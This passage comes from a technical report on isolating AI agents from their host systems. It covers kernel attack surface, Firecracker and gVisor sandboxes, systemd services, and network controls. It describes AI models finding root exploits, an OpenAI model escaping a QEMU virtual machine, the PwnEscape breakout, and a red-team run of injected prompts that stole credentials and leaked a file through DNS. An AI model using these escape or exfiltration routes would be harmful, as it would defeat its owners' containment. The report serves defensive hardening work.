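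Copy Fail alone shows that a flaw can stay in a little-used kernel interface for years, since it was there for almost nine. But the cluster of flaws found in the spring makes such cases look more common than they are. According to Red Hat, researchers who found the weakness in one part of the kernel then searched neighbouring parts for it, so they were bound to find more of the same kind.

An OpenAI audit in October 2026 gives a much better idea of the scale of the problem. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* announced that an automated system had found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel that let a local user become root, and had written a patch for each. The work cost $1.2 million. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, reports that the system used an unreleased OpenAI model.

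*$1279 за каждый root. OpenAI натравила ИИ на ядро Linux* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account of the stages. Agents first picked out 5,034 sections of code that looked worth checking, totaling 2.8 million lines, or about 7% of the kernel. In 12 hours they flagged 2,308 possible flaws. Over the next 30 hours the system wrote test programs, ran them in virtual machines and reproduced 1,724 of the flaws. It then turned the confirmed flaws into 1,169 working attacks that gave root access (948 after deduplication) and 291 demonstrations of information leaks.

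OpenAI found a mistake in its checks. In an early run, 20 of 200 successful attacks had gained root through a flaw other than the one being tested, so the company tightened the procedure. People also reviewed the causes, attacks and proposed patches before sending reports to the kernel's developers.

Multiplying 948 by 14 would not give the total for the whole kernel, because the agents chose the 7% that looked most promising. Still, there is little sign that these flaws are running out. Fikar's *OpenAI našlo 948 lokálních eskalací práv v linuxovém jádře* reports that the new model found about five times as many as a model from July, even though developers had kept patching the kernel in between.

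The audit doesn't establish how many of the 948 flaws were in features that a typical server never uses. It shows that the kernel contains many unknown flaws, some of which are surely in code that every machine needs.

### How many of them an attacker can reach

The second premise holds by default on many Linux machines, because the kernel loads a module automatically when an ordinary program tries to use the feature it provides. A feature can therefore be missing from the list of loaded modules and still be available to an attacker. Features compiled into the kernel are always present.

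OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026) reports that OpenAI's audit also tried the attacks on the setup from kernelCTF, a Google competition that pays people to break into a Linux kernel with a reduced attack surface. Only 21 of the root attacks worked there, compared with 948 on ordinary Linux with its standard protections turned on. On the kernelCTF setup, 25 of the information leaks also worked.

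The drop of almost 98% is the strongest piece of evidence for removing features, but removal probably doesn't account for all of it, because Google's setup also has extra protections and some of the attacks might have worked after adaptation. The remaining 21 attacks are still a serious number, given that everyone who entered kernelCTF in 2026 managed 26 between them. An owner who trims the kernel as thoroughly as Google does should still expect an AI-assisted attacker to find a way through.

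A container's seccomp filter and any access control rules further limit the kernel code an agent can reach. They block only what someone has thought to exclude, and Docker had not excluded AF_ALG before Copy Fail.

### What disabling a feature breaks

The third premise, that disabling unused features causes little disruption, holds best for AF_ALG. Linuxfabrik lists disk encryption, IPsec, SSH, and standard builds of OpenSSL and similar libraries as common software that does not use it. It warns only about unusual set-ups that deliberately route their encryption through the kernel.

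Rainbolt (2026) was less sure in *CVE-2026-31431*, another message to the oss-security list. Rainbolt searched the software in Debian and found four programs with code that uses the affected part of AF_ALG: bluez (Bluetooth), iwd (Wi-Fi), cryptsetup (disk encryption setup) and stress-ng (load testing). Some test code shipped with Firefox, Thunderbird and the Rust compiler uses it too. Rainbolt had not yet made any of these programs misbehave by blocking the module, although some experiments with cryptsetup were inconclusive. Rainbolt thought the block might be safe for most people.

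In *CVE-2026-31431*, a contribution to the same discussion, kernel developer Biggers (2026) calls AF_ALG a "massive, largely pointless attack surface" that has produced regular security flaws since 2010. Distributions could leave it out when they build the kernel, but general-purpose ones keep it because programs such as iwd, a Wi-Fi daemon, need it. Of these programs, only iwd seems to have had much influence on what distributions do. Millions of servers without Wi-Fi carry the interface because some laptops need it, but a server's owner can switch it off.

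Biggers also listed the algorithms used in iwd's code, and the one involved in Copy Fail was not among them. An allowlist of algorithms in the kernel would have blocked the attack and kept iwd working, and Biggers expected the developers to add one. They have already marked AF_ALG as deprecated.

Docker's experience with the older socket call is a better example of a hidden dependency. Docker's engineers know Linux well, but they expected the call to matter only for old software, and blocking it broke a lot of programs. Users noticed quickly because networking failed outright. A dependency that only appears during a rare job, such as restoring a backup, could go unnoticed for months. Linuxfabrik gives commands for checking whether any program currently has an AF_ALG socket open, but a single check, like a short recording of system calls, can miss programs that use the feature only occasionally.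 It is safer to block the feature on a few machines first and run them through a full cycle of routine jobs.

The other costs vary widely, and Héja sorts hardening measures into five groups by what they cost to run.

| Cost | Example | What the owner gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Blocking rarely used modules | Nothing, if no program needs them |
| Almost none | Loading the necessary modules, then forbidding any more until restart | The ability to add hardware or features without restarting |
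| Visibility | Disabling process tracing | Attaching a debugger to a running program |
| Some speed | Keeping different customers' work on separate processor cores | Flexibility in sharing the machine |
| Real money | Running one thread per processor core instead of two | Up to 30% of the machine's performance |

Héja puts io_uring in the group of features with the highest security risk. It accounted for 60% of the successful submissions in an earlier Google programme that paid for kernel flaws, but it can make a busy database 10% to 30% faster. A host that runs only agents has little reason to accept that risk.

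Héja works for Depot, which builds customers' software on its own cloud machines and so faces much the same problem as anyone who runs an agent's code. Before 2026, Héja regarded many of these measures as precautions that would never be needed, or as security theatre. Because of the five flaws, Héja now considers it reckless to let the kernel load whatever a program requests. Héja is one engineer giving general advice, and did not measure how much work the measures caused at Depot or whether they stopped any attack.

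Héja warns that forbidding new modules after start-up is easy on a machine with one fixed purpose but difficult on a general-purpose one, such as a host that runs many kinds of container. Teams that lock down everything tire of the warnings and begin to ignore them, so Héja recommends writing down the reason for each measure and its drawbacks. Héja also notes that many settings changed on a running machine disappear when it restarts unless someone has saved them to a configuration file, which can easily start configuration drift.

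The lock on new modules would not have stopped Copy Fail on Red Hat's systems, where the flawed code was compiled into the kernel, or on Ubuntu if a program had already loaded the module.

### The conflict over user namespaces

Whether to disable user namespaces is the hardest case to decide, because they increase the attack surface but are also used to build sandboxes. Ordinary users who can create them can reach far more kernel code, as Fragnesia demonstrated. The US Defense Department's STIG for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 therefore sets the permitted number to zero on machines that don't run containers.

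Anthropic's process sandboxes on Linux use Bubblewrap, which normally needs user namespaces to work without root. Chrome's sandbox also uses them, which matters for agents that control a browser. Setting the user namespace limit to zero can therefore protect the kernel but disable the agent's own sandbox. An administrator who applied the stricter baseline without also setting Claude Code's `failIfUnavailable` could end up with an agent running unsandboxed, with full access to the user's account. A limit of zero also prevents Docker from mapping a container's root account to an unprivileged account on the host.

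Since version 24.04, Ubuntu has let a program use the extra powers of a user namespace only if an AppArmor profile permits it. An administrator can allow bubblewrap and refuse everything else. The exemption has to be narrow, because an agent that can start the exempted program itself may be able to use those powers through it.

The right setting for user namespaces depends on which boundary the owner relies on. If every agent runs in a container that Docker starts as root, nothing inside the container normally needs to create a user namespace, and Docker's default seccomp filter already blocks it. Somebody who installs a second sandbox inside the container may find that it won't start and turn off the whole filter to fix it, but this weakens the outer boundary too much to justify adding the inner one. On a developer's laptop that relies on bubblewrap, user namespaces have to stay available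 to bubblewrap, so the owner should accept the larger attack surface and patch promptly. A process sandbox built only on Landlock and seccomp avoids the choice because neither needs user namespaces.

### Removing features or patching flaws

OpenAI concluded from its audit, Antipov reports, that developers should release patches faster and that processes need stronger isolation. By the end of the ten-day study, the kernel's developers had fixed 61 of the 948 flaws in the main version and prepared patches for 43 more. That is fast for volunteer software, but it covers only 11% of the flaws. The system had written a patch for every flaw, so the delay was mostly in human review. Each fix then had to pass through the distributions and reach individual machines, which took Ubuntu more than four weeks for Copy Fail, even though the whole industry was watching.

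Finding an attack has also become much cheaper. According to OpenNET, OpenAI spent an average of $1,279 per flaw, while hacking competitions have paid $20,000 to $70,000 for a comparable attack. That ratio overstates the saving, because prize money isn't the same as the cost of the work. Even so, an attacker with a similar model could afford to search obscure parts of the kernel that weren't previously worth a specialist's time.

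This favours removing features first. An administrator can block fifty unused modules in an afternoon, without knowing which contain flaws or waiting for anyone's review. Each flaw needs its own patch, and the machine is exposed until that patch is successfully applied. The kernelCTF result also supports this, even after allowing generously for Google's other protections.

However, only features that an agent's host doesn't use can be switched off, and flaws in the rest have to be patched. No one can switch off the code that manages memory, opens files or starts programs, and at least some of the 21 attacks that worked on Google's setup presumably went through such code. AI also helps defenders by making patches easier to write, and if the developers can review them quickly, the number of flaws in essential code may fall over the next few years.

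An owner who wants to depend less on either can stop sharing the kernel with the agent. For shared machines that run AI-generated code, Bugcrowd advised moving to microVMs or gVisor. But OpenNET reports that during the audit one of OpenAI's agents came across a flaw in QEMU, the program that simulated the test machines, and wrote a working attack for that as well.

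## Firecracker and other small virtual machines

A virtual machine makes flaws like Copy Fail much less dangerous to the host. The agent's programs make their system calls to the virtual machine's own kernel, called the guest kernel, so an agent that exploits such a flaw becomes root only inside the virtual machine. To reach the host, it also has to break through the software that runs the virtual machine, and the amount of that software varies greatly between products.

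### How a virtual machine is built

Modern processors can run a guest's code directly, at nearly full speed, in a mode that confines it to memory the host has assigned. When the guest does something this mode doesn't allow, such as contacting a device, the processor pauses it and returns control to the host. On Linux, KVM, part of the host's kernel, manages this switching. An ordinary program on the host, called a virtual machine monitor, sets up the virtual machine and simulates its hardware. QEMU and Firecracker are both monitors. KVM and the monitor together form the hypervisor.

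When an agent saves a file, the guest kernel works out which blocks of its disk to change, writes a request into memory that the monitor can also read, and signals the simulated disk. The monitor checks that the request stays within the disk and the guest's memory, then writes the data to a file on the host using system calls to the host's kernel.

Each simulated device is therefore host code that takes input from the guest. An agent with root in the guest can send a device any request, including malformed ones. If the device's code mishandles such a request, the agent may gain control of the monitor, which is a process on the host. Even an unused simulated sound card adds this risk, because the agent can still send it requests.

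### QEMU and Firecracker

QEMU is a general-purpose monitor that can simulate many kinds of computer. Amazon Web Services (AWS) built Firecracker for one purpose, to run customers' short programs and containers on shared servers, and published the code in December 2018. The paper *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) compares the two.

| | QEMU | Firecracker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated devices | More than 40, including USB, video and audio | Network card, disk, serial port, part of a keyboard controller |
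| Code | More than 1.4 million lines | About 50,000 lines |
| Kinds of system call to the host | Up to 270 | 24 |
| Extra memory per machine | About 131 MB | About 3 MB |
| Time to start a minimal kernel | About twice as long as Firecracker, once Firecracker is configured | Under 125 ms to the customer's own code |

Agache and colleagues worked for Amazon, but they compiled QEMU with a minimal set of options, so an ordinary installation would probably have done even worse in the comparison. They also reported that Firecracker was slower at disk and network access. It managed about 13,000 small disk reads a second on hardware capable of more than 340,000, and about 15 gigabits of network traffic a second where the host alone managed 44. These limits would rarely matter for an agent that waits a second or more for each model response, but they might noticeably slow one that compiles a large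 project.

Firecracker is small because it leaves out many features. It can't run Windows without major changes, and it provides no graphics hardware. Most agents that work from a Linux command line need neither, but an agent that tests Windows programs or trains a model on a graphics processor needs a different virtual machine monitor that exposes more host code.

Firecracker has also grown. Its FAQ lists six devices, including two later additions, vsock, which is a direct channel between guest and host, and a device that returns unused memory to the host. By January 2026, its README also listed a source of random numbers, a form of persistent memory and a way to add memory to a running machine. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) puts the code at 85,000 lines. The 2020 version did not support PCI, the standard way of attaching devices in a PC. A later version added it,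 and one of the two Firecracker flaws published in 2026 was in that code. A baseline should therefore list the devices that each machine may have, as well as naming Firecracker.

### The jailer

Firecracker comes with a second program, the jailer, which confines the monitor before the guest starts. The jailer gives the monitor a private folder with only the files the virtual machine needs, isolates its view of processes and the network, and removes its root privileges. The monitor also runs under a seccomp filter. An agent that takes over the monitor is still inside this sandbox.

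Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that Firecracker's current system call filter allows 55 kinds of call, while Docker's default profile allows 361 unconditionally. They also ran a trivial command and a data-analysis script in several sandboxes, 100 times each, and counted the kinds of system call that reached the host.

| Sandbox | Trivial command | Data-analysis script |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firecracker | 13 | 13 |
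| gVisor | 33 | 41 |
| Ordinary container | 57 | 62 |

Firecracker's number stayed the same because the script made its system calls to the guest kernel, and the monitor did the same few jobs either way. This largely solves the problem of writing a seccomp filter for a coding agent, because the filter covers only the monitor, whose code is fixed, and nobody has to predict which calls the agent's next script will make.

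The jailer is optional, so a baseline should require it. Firecracker's guide to setting up hosts recommends giving each virtual machine its own user ID, so that a process that escapes from one jail cannot access another machine's files. The other of Firecracker's two 2026 flaws was in the jailer itself, so the baseline should also set a minimum version. Products that include Firecracker may not update it promptly. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the version E2B installs by default on a customer's own servers was 399 days old.

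### What a virtual-machine baseline should specify

Many owners will run agents in QEMU or a desktop product instead of Firecracker, so a baseline has to include some requirements that Firecracker meets by design.

| Item | Requirement | What the owner gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Devices | A disk, one channel for data and, if needed, a text console | USB, sound, graphics |
| Display | Off | Watching the agent's screen |
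| Clipboard | Not shared with the host | Pasting screenshots to the agent |
| Host folders | None unless the task needs one, and read-only where possible | Direct editing of the user's files |
| Nested virtualization | Off | Virtual machines inside the agent's own |
| Processor-flaw mitigations | On | Some speed |
| Host kernel | At or above a stated patched version | Uninterrupted running |
| Guest kernel | Only the drivers and features the task needs | The convenience of a standard kernel |
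| Lifetime | One task, with a time limit | Files and caches from earlier tasks |

The security company Trail of Bits warns in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* that even an ordinary feature such as a display adds attack surface. Agents can still operate a browser on a machine with no display or simulated graphics card, because the browser can draw pages in the guest's own memory and the harness can collect screenshots as files.

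Through a shared clipboard, an agent could read passwords the user copies, or replace the contents with a command that the user then pastes into a terminal on the host. But coding agents such as Claude Code accept pasted screenshots, and Prasakis treats sharing images through the clipboard as one of the capabilities that make a sandbox usable. Saving the screenshot to a folder the agent can read takes a few more seconds and doesn't expose everything else the user copies.

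Shared folders are harder to give up. Sharing one lets the guest reach the host's file-handling code, so Agache and colleagues left the feature out of Firecracker. A Firecracker guest instead gets a simulated disk, which the host handles only as numbered blocks. For an agent that reviews code, the owner can copy the repository onto a disk image and attach it read-only.

Retrieving an agent's code changes by opening its disk image directly on the host is unsafe, because the host's kernel has to interpret a file system that the agent may have corrupted on purpose. It is safer for the guest to send back individual files through a narrow channel. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a design that gives every agent job its own Firecracker machine, returns changes file by file, with a separate decision on each. A person or program still has to inspect the files, because a virtual machine doesn't protect against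 a script that the agent wrote and the user later runs on the host.

The data channel can be a simulated network card or vsock. In the Firecracker set-up that Anthropic describes, the virtual machine has no external network card, and all traffic goes through vsock to a proxy on the host. *Tracekit Box* also uses vsock, because it lets the host control exactly which channels the guest gets. Using vsock instead of a network card removes one simulated device and keeps the guest's raw network traffic away from the host's networking code. However, Linux's vsock code has had serious flaws of its own.

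### Nested virtualization and processor flaws

Nested virtualization lets a guest start its own virtual machines. It exposes much more of KVM to the agent, and an owner may not realise it is on. Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested arrakis, a sandbox for agents built on the Cloud Hypervisor monitor, and found that an ordinary program in the guest could open the virtualization interface by default. iximiuz Labs' *Running Firecracker Under the Jailer*, an online course, is unavailable because the site has switched off nested virtualization after serious flaws in KVM and the Linux kernel. Few agents need the feature, and those that do, for instance to run a phone emulator, should have a host to themselves.

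This setting can conflict with using Firecracker. Firecracker needs access to KVM, which an ordinary rented cloud server often lacks because it is itself a virtual machine. AWS's instructions use a bare-metal server, a whole physical machine, which costs more. An ordinary server with nested virtualization turned on is cheaper but exposes the cloud provider's hypervisor to more requests. The provider may accept this, since it has to defend against hostile customers anyway.

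Processor flaws such as Spectre and Meltdown let a program infer the contents of memory it isn't allowed to read, even across virtual machine boundaries. Linux has mitigations for these flaws, which some owners turn off to gain speed, but a host for agents should keep them on.

Agache and colleagues recommend several further steps. The one that reduces performance most is disabling simultaneous multithreading, which lets one processor core run two streams of work at once. They also advise against merging identical pages of memory from different virtual machines, which saves space but can reveal information about one machine's memory to another through timing. They consider all the steps necessary in a public cloud but accept that users with less demanding requirements may skip some.

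Firecracker's *Production Host Setup Recommendations* suggests disabling simultaneous multithreading with the boot option `nosmt=force` on hosts that serve several customers. An administrator can check the setting by reading `/sys/devices/system/cpu/smt/control`, which should contain `forceoff` or `notsupported`. A company should accept the loss of speed, up to 30% by Héja's estimate, if agents working for different customers share a host. If all the agents on the host handle the same data, the company could reasonably leave multithreading on.

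### The guest kernel and the life of a machine

Amazon's recommended guest kernel contains almost no drivers and cannot load modules. Compressed, it takes up 4 MB, while Ubuntu 18.04's kernel takes up 6.7 MB plus 44 MB of modules. Ubuntu's kernel also took 900 ms longer to start, partly because it looked for old devices that Firecracker doesn't simulate.

A small guest kernel improves security too, though less obviously. Agache and colleagues assume that the guest kernel is hostile, so the host should be safe whatever the guest runs. But if the harness runs inside the virtual machine with its tools, the guest kernel protects the harness's settings and logs from the agent. A small kernel also makes it harder for the agent to gain root access, which the agent usually needs to send malformed requests to the virtual machine's devices.

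Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested whether code in each sandbox could reach 14 kernel features with a history of serious flaws. It reached 5 in gVisor, 7 in E2B's Firecracker virtual machine and 11 in an ordinary container. They attribute E2B's low number to Firecracker's seccomp filter, but that filter covers the virtual machine monitor and doesn't affect system calls inside the guest. The container's 11 features are in the host's kernel, while E2B's 7 are in the guest's, so an owner could reduce that number by building a smaller guest kernel.

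Amazon's Lambda service reuses a virtual machine for up to 12 hours, but only for one customer's program. Agents have a stronger reason to start each task on a fresh machine, because an instruction injected through one document can lead the agent to alter a file that affects the next task. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, recommends a short-lived sandbox for each session and warns that a sandbox kept across users can carry contamination between them. Trail of Bits also advises a pristine environment for each use and a limit on how long an agent can operate.

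The machine starts in 125 ms. Lambda keeps a few already booted, and at that speed it needs only one spare for every eight new machines per second. Preparing the agent's workspace takes longer, since a coding agent may spend minutes installing packages before it can run a test. Building those packages into the disk image removes most of the delay.

### gVisor and Kata Containers

gVisor reduces access to the host's kernel without a virtual machine's simulated hardware. The part that handles the container's system calls, Sentry, is an ordinary program. A second program, Gofer, passes file requests to the host, as *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) describes. Sentry's own seccomp filter allows 84 kinds of call to the host.

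gVisor therefore removes direct access to the host's kernel but still relies on that kernel for the calls Sentry makes. Zhan and colleagues rate its isolation below that of a full virtual machine for this reason. They also point out that it lacks some system calls, so certain programs won't run. It reveals slightly more about the host too. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests, code in gVisor could read the host's total memory and hardware model, while code in E2B's Firecracker machine found nothing that identified the host.

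Its cost depends heavily on the work.

| Work | Slowdown under gVisor |
| --- | --- |
| Pure computation | Almost none |
| Simple system calls | About twice as slow |
| Reading a file from start to finish | About 20% to 40% |
| Opening and closing many files | 10 to 200 times slower at worst |
| Opening a network connection | 2 to 5 ms more |

The figures for file reading and network connections come from *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for healthcare agents. The other figures come from Anthropic. The overhead hardly affected the healthcare agents because they spend most of their time waiting for a model, which takes 500 to 3,000 ms to answer.

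Kata Containers runs each container in its own small virtual machine while letting administrators keep their usual container tools. The agent's code gets a separate guest kernel, so almost any Linux program runs. Zhan and colleagues note that Kata uses more memory than Docker and starts more slowly, but they give no measurements. Kata can run on several virtual machine monitors, including QEMU and Firecracker. A baseline that requires Kata should also name the monitor, because otherwise an agent could be left with QEMU's long list of devices.

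Kubernetes, which manages containers across many servers, lets an administrator choose gVisor or Kata for each workload with one setting. gVisor is easier to use on rented servers because it doesn't need access to KVM, and it suits agents that mostly call online services. Kata with a small monitor is better for agents that build software, if the servers support it.

Published flaws offer some evidence about how the designs compare. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted those published in the two years to May 2026 and noted which ones could do more to the host than leak information.

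| Software | Published flaws | Could let code affect the host |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firecracker | 2 | 2 |
| gVisor | 3 | 0 |
| runc, which starts ordinary containers | 4 | 4 |
| libkrun, another microVM monitor | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are too small to rank the products, and they partly reflect how hard people have looked for flaws. libkrun has no recorded flaws, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no public programme that tests it with large numbers of random inputs, so they treat libkrun as unmeasured. Linux had about 3,500 published flaws in the same period. Most are in code that a given host never runs, but the total is a good reason to worry more about the kernel than about the monitor.

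### How far a smaller attack surface helps

In an August 2026 test by Trail of Bits, an OpenAI model specialised in security escaped from a general-purpose QEMU virtual machine, even after the tester had updated and trimmed the software. The model did not escape from Firecracker in the time allowed. The test involved only one tester and one computer, and Trail of Bits says the model might have succeeded with more time. The result is still good evidence that the choice of virtual machine monitor matters, because the same model attacked both.

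Two months later, The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reported a flaw in the host's Linux kernel that let a guest read the host's memory, and said a patch was available. A researcher found the flaw during a security challenge run by Vercel, a cloud company that runs customers' code in Firecracker machines, and also used it to break out of the virtual machine in lab tests. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* describes the flaw as undercutting sandboxes that rely on several layers of defence.

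The fault was outside Firecracker's code, and cutting its device list down to a network card would not have removed it. Firecracker's designers left networking, storage and the sharing of processor time to Linux because those parts of Linux had been heavily used for years and Amazon's staff knew how to run them. Agache and colleagues acknowledge that this makes Firecracker depend on more code. They defend the choice by citing research that found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code, which in their experience is mostly the code a virtual machine monitor uses.

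That defence is weaker now. The October flaw was in networking code, and the researcher found it with an AI model's help. Heavy use exposes bugs that occur in normal operation, but an AI system can search for bugs that only unusual input triggers. OpenAI's audit of the kernel suggests that many such bugs remain, although nobody has counted how many a Firecracker guest could reach.

An agent in a small virtual machine still has far fewer ways to attack the host than one in a container, and the attacks require more skill and time. This is probably enough protection for an agent that a web page might mislead, if the host is well maintained. If the model can find new kernel flaws, the owner should assume the boundary may fail and limit what the agent would gain by escaping. The host should then hold only the credentials and data that the agent's task needs, and should not run other agents that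 handle more sensitive data.

The host still needs unnecessary kernel modules blocked and kernel patches applied promptly, as it does with containers. A virtual machine with no network card would probably not have exposed the code containing the October flaw, which is another reason to prefer vsock where the task allows it. Unexplained host crashes deserve investigation because a failed escape attempt can cause them.

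Vercel points out that an agent can escape containment without breaking out of its virtual machine if the owner has overlooked a network path. Vercel's sandboxes therefore rely on network controls on the host as well as on Firecracker.

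## Unneeded services and outbound connections

An owner looking for overlooked network paths should start with the host's own services. A service is a program that runs in the background, such as a log collector or a print server. On most Linux distributions, a program called systemd starts and supervises services, and administrators control it with the `systemctl` command.

### Finding what runs and what listens

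`systemctl list-units --type service` lists the active services. `systemctl list-unit-files --type service` lists every installed service and whether it starts at boot. Red Hat's *Managing system services with systemctl* includes sample output in which the first command returns 46 entries and the second 208, so a baseline that covered only active services would miss most of the services the machine could run.

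The command `ss -tulpn` lists the programs that are waiting for network connections. Red Hat explains that an entry beginning with 127.0.0.1 or ::1 is on the loopback address, while an asterisk means that the program listens on every network interface. An agent that runs directly on the host, or in a container that shares the host's network, can reach everything on 127.0.0.1, so the loopback entries matter too, although administrators of ordinary servers mostly worry about the asterisks. Unix sockets such as `docker.sock` have no port number, so `ss -xlp` lists them separately.

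The administrator then has to find out what depends on each service. Red Hat gives the example of dhclient, which obtains a network address for the machine and can be removed if the server has a fixed address. `systemctl list-dependencies --reverse` shows which other services rely on a service. The administrator should remove any service that no task or other service needs.

### Stopping, disabling, masking and uninstalling

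| Action | Effect on a running service | After a restart | Can anything still start it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | Ends it | It returns if it was enabled | Yes |
| Disable | None, unless the command includes `--now` | It does not start by itself | Yes, a person or another service can |
| Mask | None, unless the command includes `--now` | It does not start | No, until someone unmasks it |
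| Uninstall | The administrator should stop it first | It is gone | No, until someone reinstalls it |

Stopping a service is useful for testing whether anything breaks. Uninstalling it is the best permanent choice because that also removes the program file. Masking only stops systemd from starting the service, so an agent with a command line could still run the program directly, but it is the right choice when another package needs the software to be present. Tenable's *2.1.11 Ensure print server services are not in use*, a copy of an older CIS item, puts uninstalling before masking for CUPS, the usual Linux print system.

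The CIS item lists two units to stop, `cups.service` and `cups.socket`. The socket makes systemd listen on the print server's behalf and start it when something connects, so an administrator who disables only the service may find it running again. According to the *systemctl(1)* manual page, the command prints a warning that names any active triggers, such as this socket, but nobody sees the warning if a script runs the command. Red Hat's installation advice is to run `systemctl mask cups`, which leaves an already running print server up until somebody stops it or restarts the machine.

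Masking places a link in the directory where administrators keep their own service files. It usually fails for a service that the organisation wrote itself, because the service's own file is already there. In that case the administrator has to delete the file.

A baseline should check both whether a service is enabled and whether it is running. `systemctl is-enabled cups` should print "masked" or "not-found", and `systemctl is-active cups` should not print "active". The check has to read the printed word because `is-enabled` returns a failure code for both disabled and masked services.

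### The per-user service manager

Systemd also runs a service manager, `user@.service`, for each logged-in user. *Admin Hardening Options*, a guide for shared research computers that accompanies a sandbox for coding agents, tells administrators to use one command to mask it for all users on any machine where the sandbox relies on Landlock alone. As of kernel 6.11, Landlock could not stop a program from connecting to a Unix socket, so an agent could contact the service manager, which runs outside the sandbox with all of the user's rights.

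According to the guide, the change also means that people who sign files with the encryption program GPG have to start its helper by hand, and any personal background services stop working. This rarely matters on the login machines of a research cluster, where few people depend on such services, but it would be more annoying on a developer's desktop. Sandboxes built on bubblewrap or the similar tool Firejail don't need the change because they hide the socket from the agent. The guide is one person's analysis, tested on a few systems without a formal security review, so administrators should try the setting on one machine first.

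### Hosts without remote login or a shell

Some operating systems for container hosts leave out most services. According to AWS, its Bottlerocket system has no SSH server, shell or package manager. Sidero Labs' Talos Linux also omits all three. InfoQ (2025) counts more than 250 programs in Bottlerocket and 12 in Talos, while Sidero Labs gives a figure of under 50 for Talos. Flatcar Linux, a less strict alternative, keeps SSH and lets administrators load kernel modules on a running machine.

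A baseline must also cover how administrators get in. Bottlerocket has a management interface on a Unix socket. Bottlerocket's *API Driven* says that a container can use it only if the socket is mounted and the container has a particular SELinux label. A "control container", which is on by default, runs AWS's remote management software, so anyone with suitable AWS permissions can open a shell session through it even though the host has no SSH server. The baseline for agents on Bottlerocket should therefore forbid the socket mount and the label, and limit who holds the AWS permissions. Talos accepts commands only through a network interface, and Sidero Labs' *Talos Linux* (2025) says that both sides must present certificates to use it. The administrator's certificate must therefore stay off every machine that agents use.

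These systems suit a company that runs many agents in containers and replaces machines instead of repairing them. They are less suitable for a small team. Talos runs only Kubernetes, and inspecting a Bottlerocket host requires starting a shell from a special container. Scanners that log in over SSH won't work on either. A minimal host also doesn't remove any shell included in the agent's own container image.

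### What testers found within reach

Many of the services an agent can reach are on other machines. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests that their team at IBM Research ran in 2025 on proprietary agent products. One product was an assistant that found and fixed bugs in GitHub repositories. The other let customers build chatbots with tools that ran Python code. In both tests, the team managed to run its own commands in the agent's container and then explored from there.

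The bug-fixing assistant's container could connect to any outside server the testers chose and could reach internal storage that held copies of other customers' repositories. The chatbot platform had no outbound restrictions either. Its environment variables (named values that every program in the container can read) listed the addresses of internal services, and its container still held files from earlier sessions.

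The bug-fixing assistant's developers had assumed their cloud environment was safe because it had hosted ordinary applications without trouble. Its monitoring was designed to detect suspicious activity from outside addresses, so the agent's requests, which came from a trusted internal service, raised no alarm. Two products are a small sample, and both tests are more than a year old, but an organisation that moves agents onto existing infrastructure could easily repeat the mistake.

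The table gives a baseline entry for each of the services that agents most often reach without needing them. In Kubernetes, a pod is a container, or a few containers that belong together, and a network policy lists the connections that a pod may make or receive.

| Service | Baseline line | Test from inside the agent's environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name lookup (DNS) | None if a proxy does the lookups, otherwise only the organisation's own DNS servers | A lookup sent to a public DNS server fails |
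| Cloud metadata address, 169.254.169.254 | Blocked, and the server's cloud role holds no rights that agents should not have | A request to the address fails |
| Container engine's socket | Never mounted | The file `docker.sock` does not exist |
| Kubernetes control interface | No account token in the pod, and a network policy blocks the connection | A connection to the interface fails |
| Printing | Uninstalled, or masked if another package needs it | A connection to port 631 on the host fails |
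| Neighbouring workloads | All connections refused except those to the proxy | A connection to a test pod fails |
| SSH and mail | Outbound connections blocked | A connection to an outside test server fails |

Cloud providers use the metadata address to give a server information about itself, often including temporary credentials for the provider's services. Programs on the server can normally request these credentials without a password, so an agent that can reach the address may gain the server's access to storage or databases. Blocking the address breaks any tool that gets its credentials this way, but the proxy can supply them instead.

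Kubernetes lets pods contact each other freely unless a network policy forbids it. By default, it also gives each pod a token for the Kubernetes API. Setting `automountServiceAccountToken: false` prevents this.

*Admin Hardening Options* adds a measure designed for agents, in which the sandbox replaces each mail program with a small script that prints the policy and exits. Without the script, a blocked connection would time out after about 30 seconds, and the agent might mistake this for a temporary fault and keep trying.

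### A test of credentials, the control interface and DNS

Red Hat (2026) measured the effect of some of these lines in May, using OpenClaw on its Kubernetes platform, OpenShift. The tester used a version of Qwen3.5 without its trained refusals, so that only the infrastructure could stop an attack, and sent 91 hostile prompts to each of three set-ups. The first had no added controls. The second ran the agent's tools in a separate pod with no credentials and a network policy that allowed only DNS. The third added a classifier that screened prompts for injected instructions.

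In the first set-up, between 50% and 67% of the attempts to steal credentials succeeded, as did 40% of the attempts to misuse the Kubernetes control interface. All of them failed in the second set-up. The 15 probes supplied an average of about six prompts each, so the first set-up's percentages are rough. The drop to zero is more reliable because the tools' pod in the second set-up held no credentials and had no route to the control interface.

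The policy still allowed DNS lookups to any server, and the tester used them to send the contents of a system file to an outside address. A rule allowing only the address of the cluster's DNS service matched nothing, because Kubernetes replaces that address with the address of a particular DNS pod before it applies the policy. The rule that worked identified the DNS pods by their labels and allowed port 5353, the port they listen on in OpenShift.

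Even under that rule, an agent could leak a little data in the names it looks up, because an organisation's DNS server normally forwards unfamiliar names to outside servers. It is safest to give the agent no DNS access, which is possible if a proxy looks up the names instead.

### One proxy and an outbound allowlist

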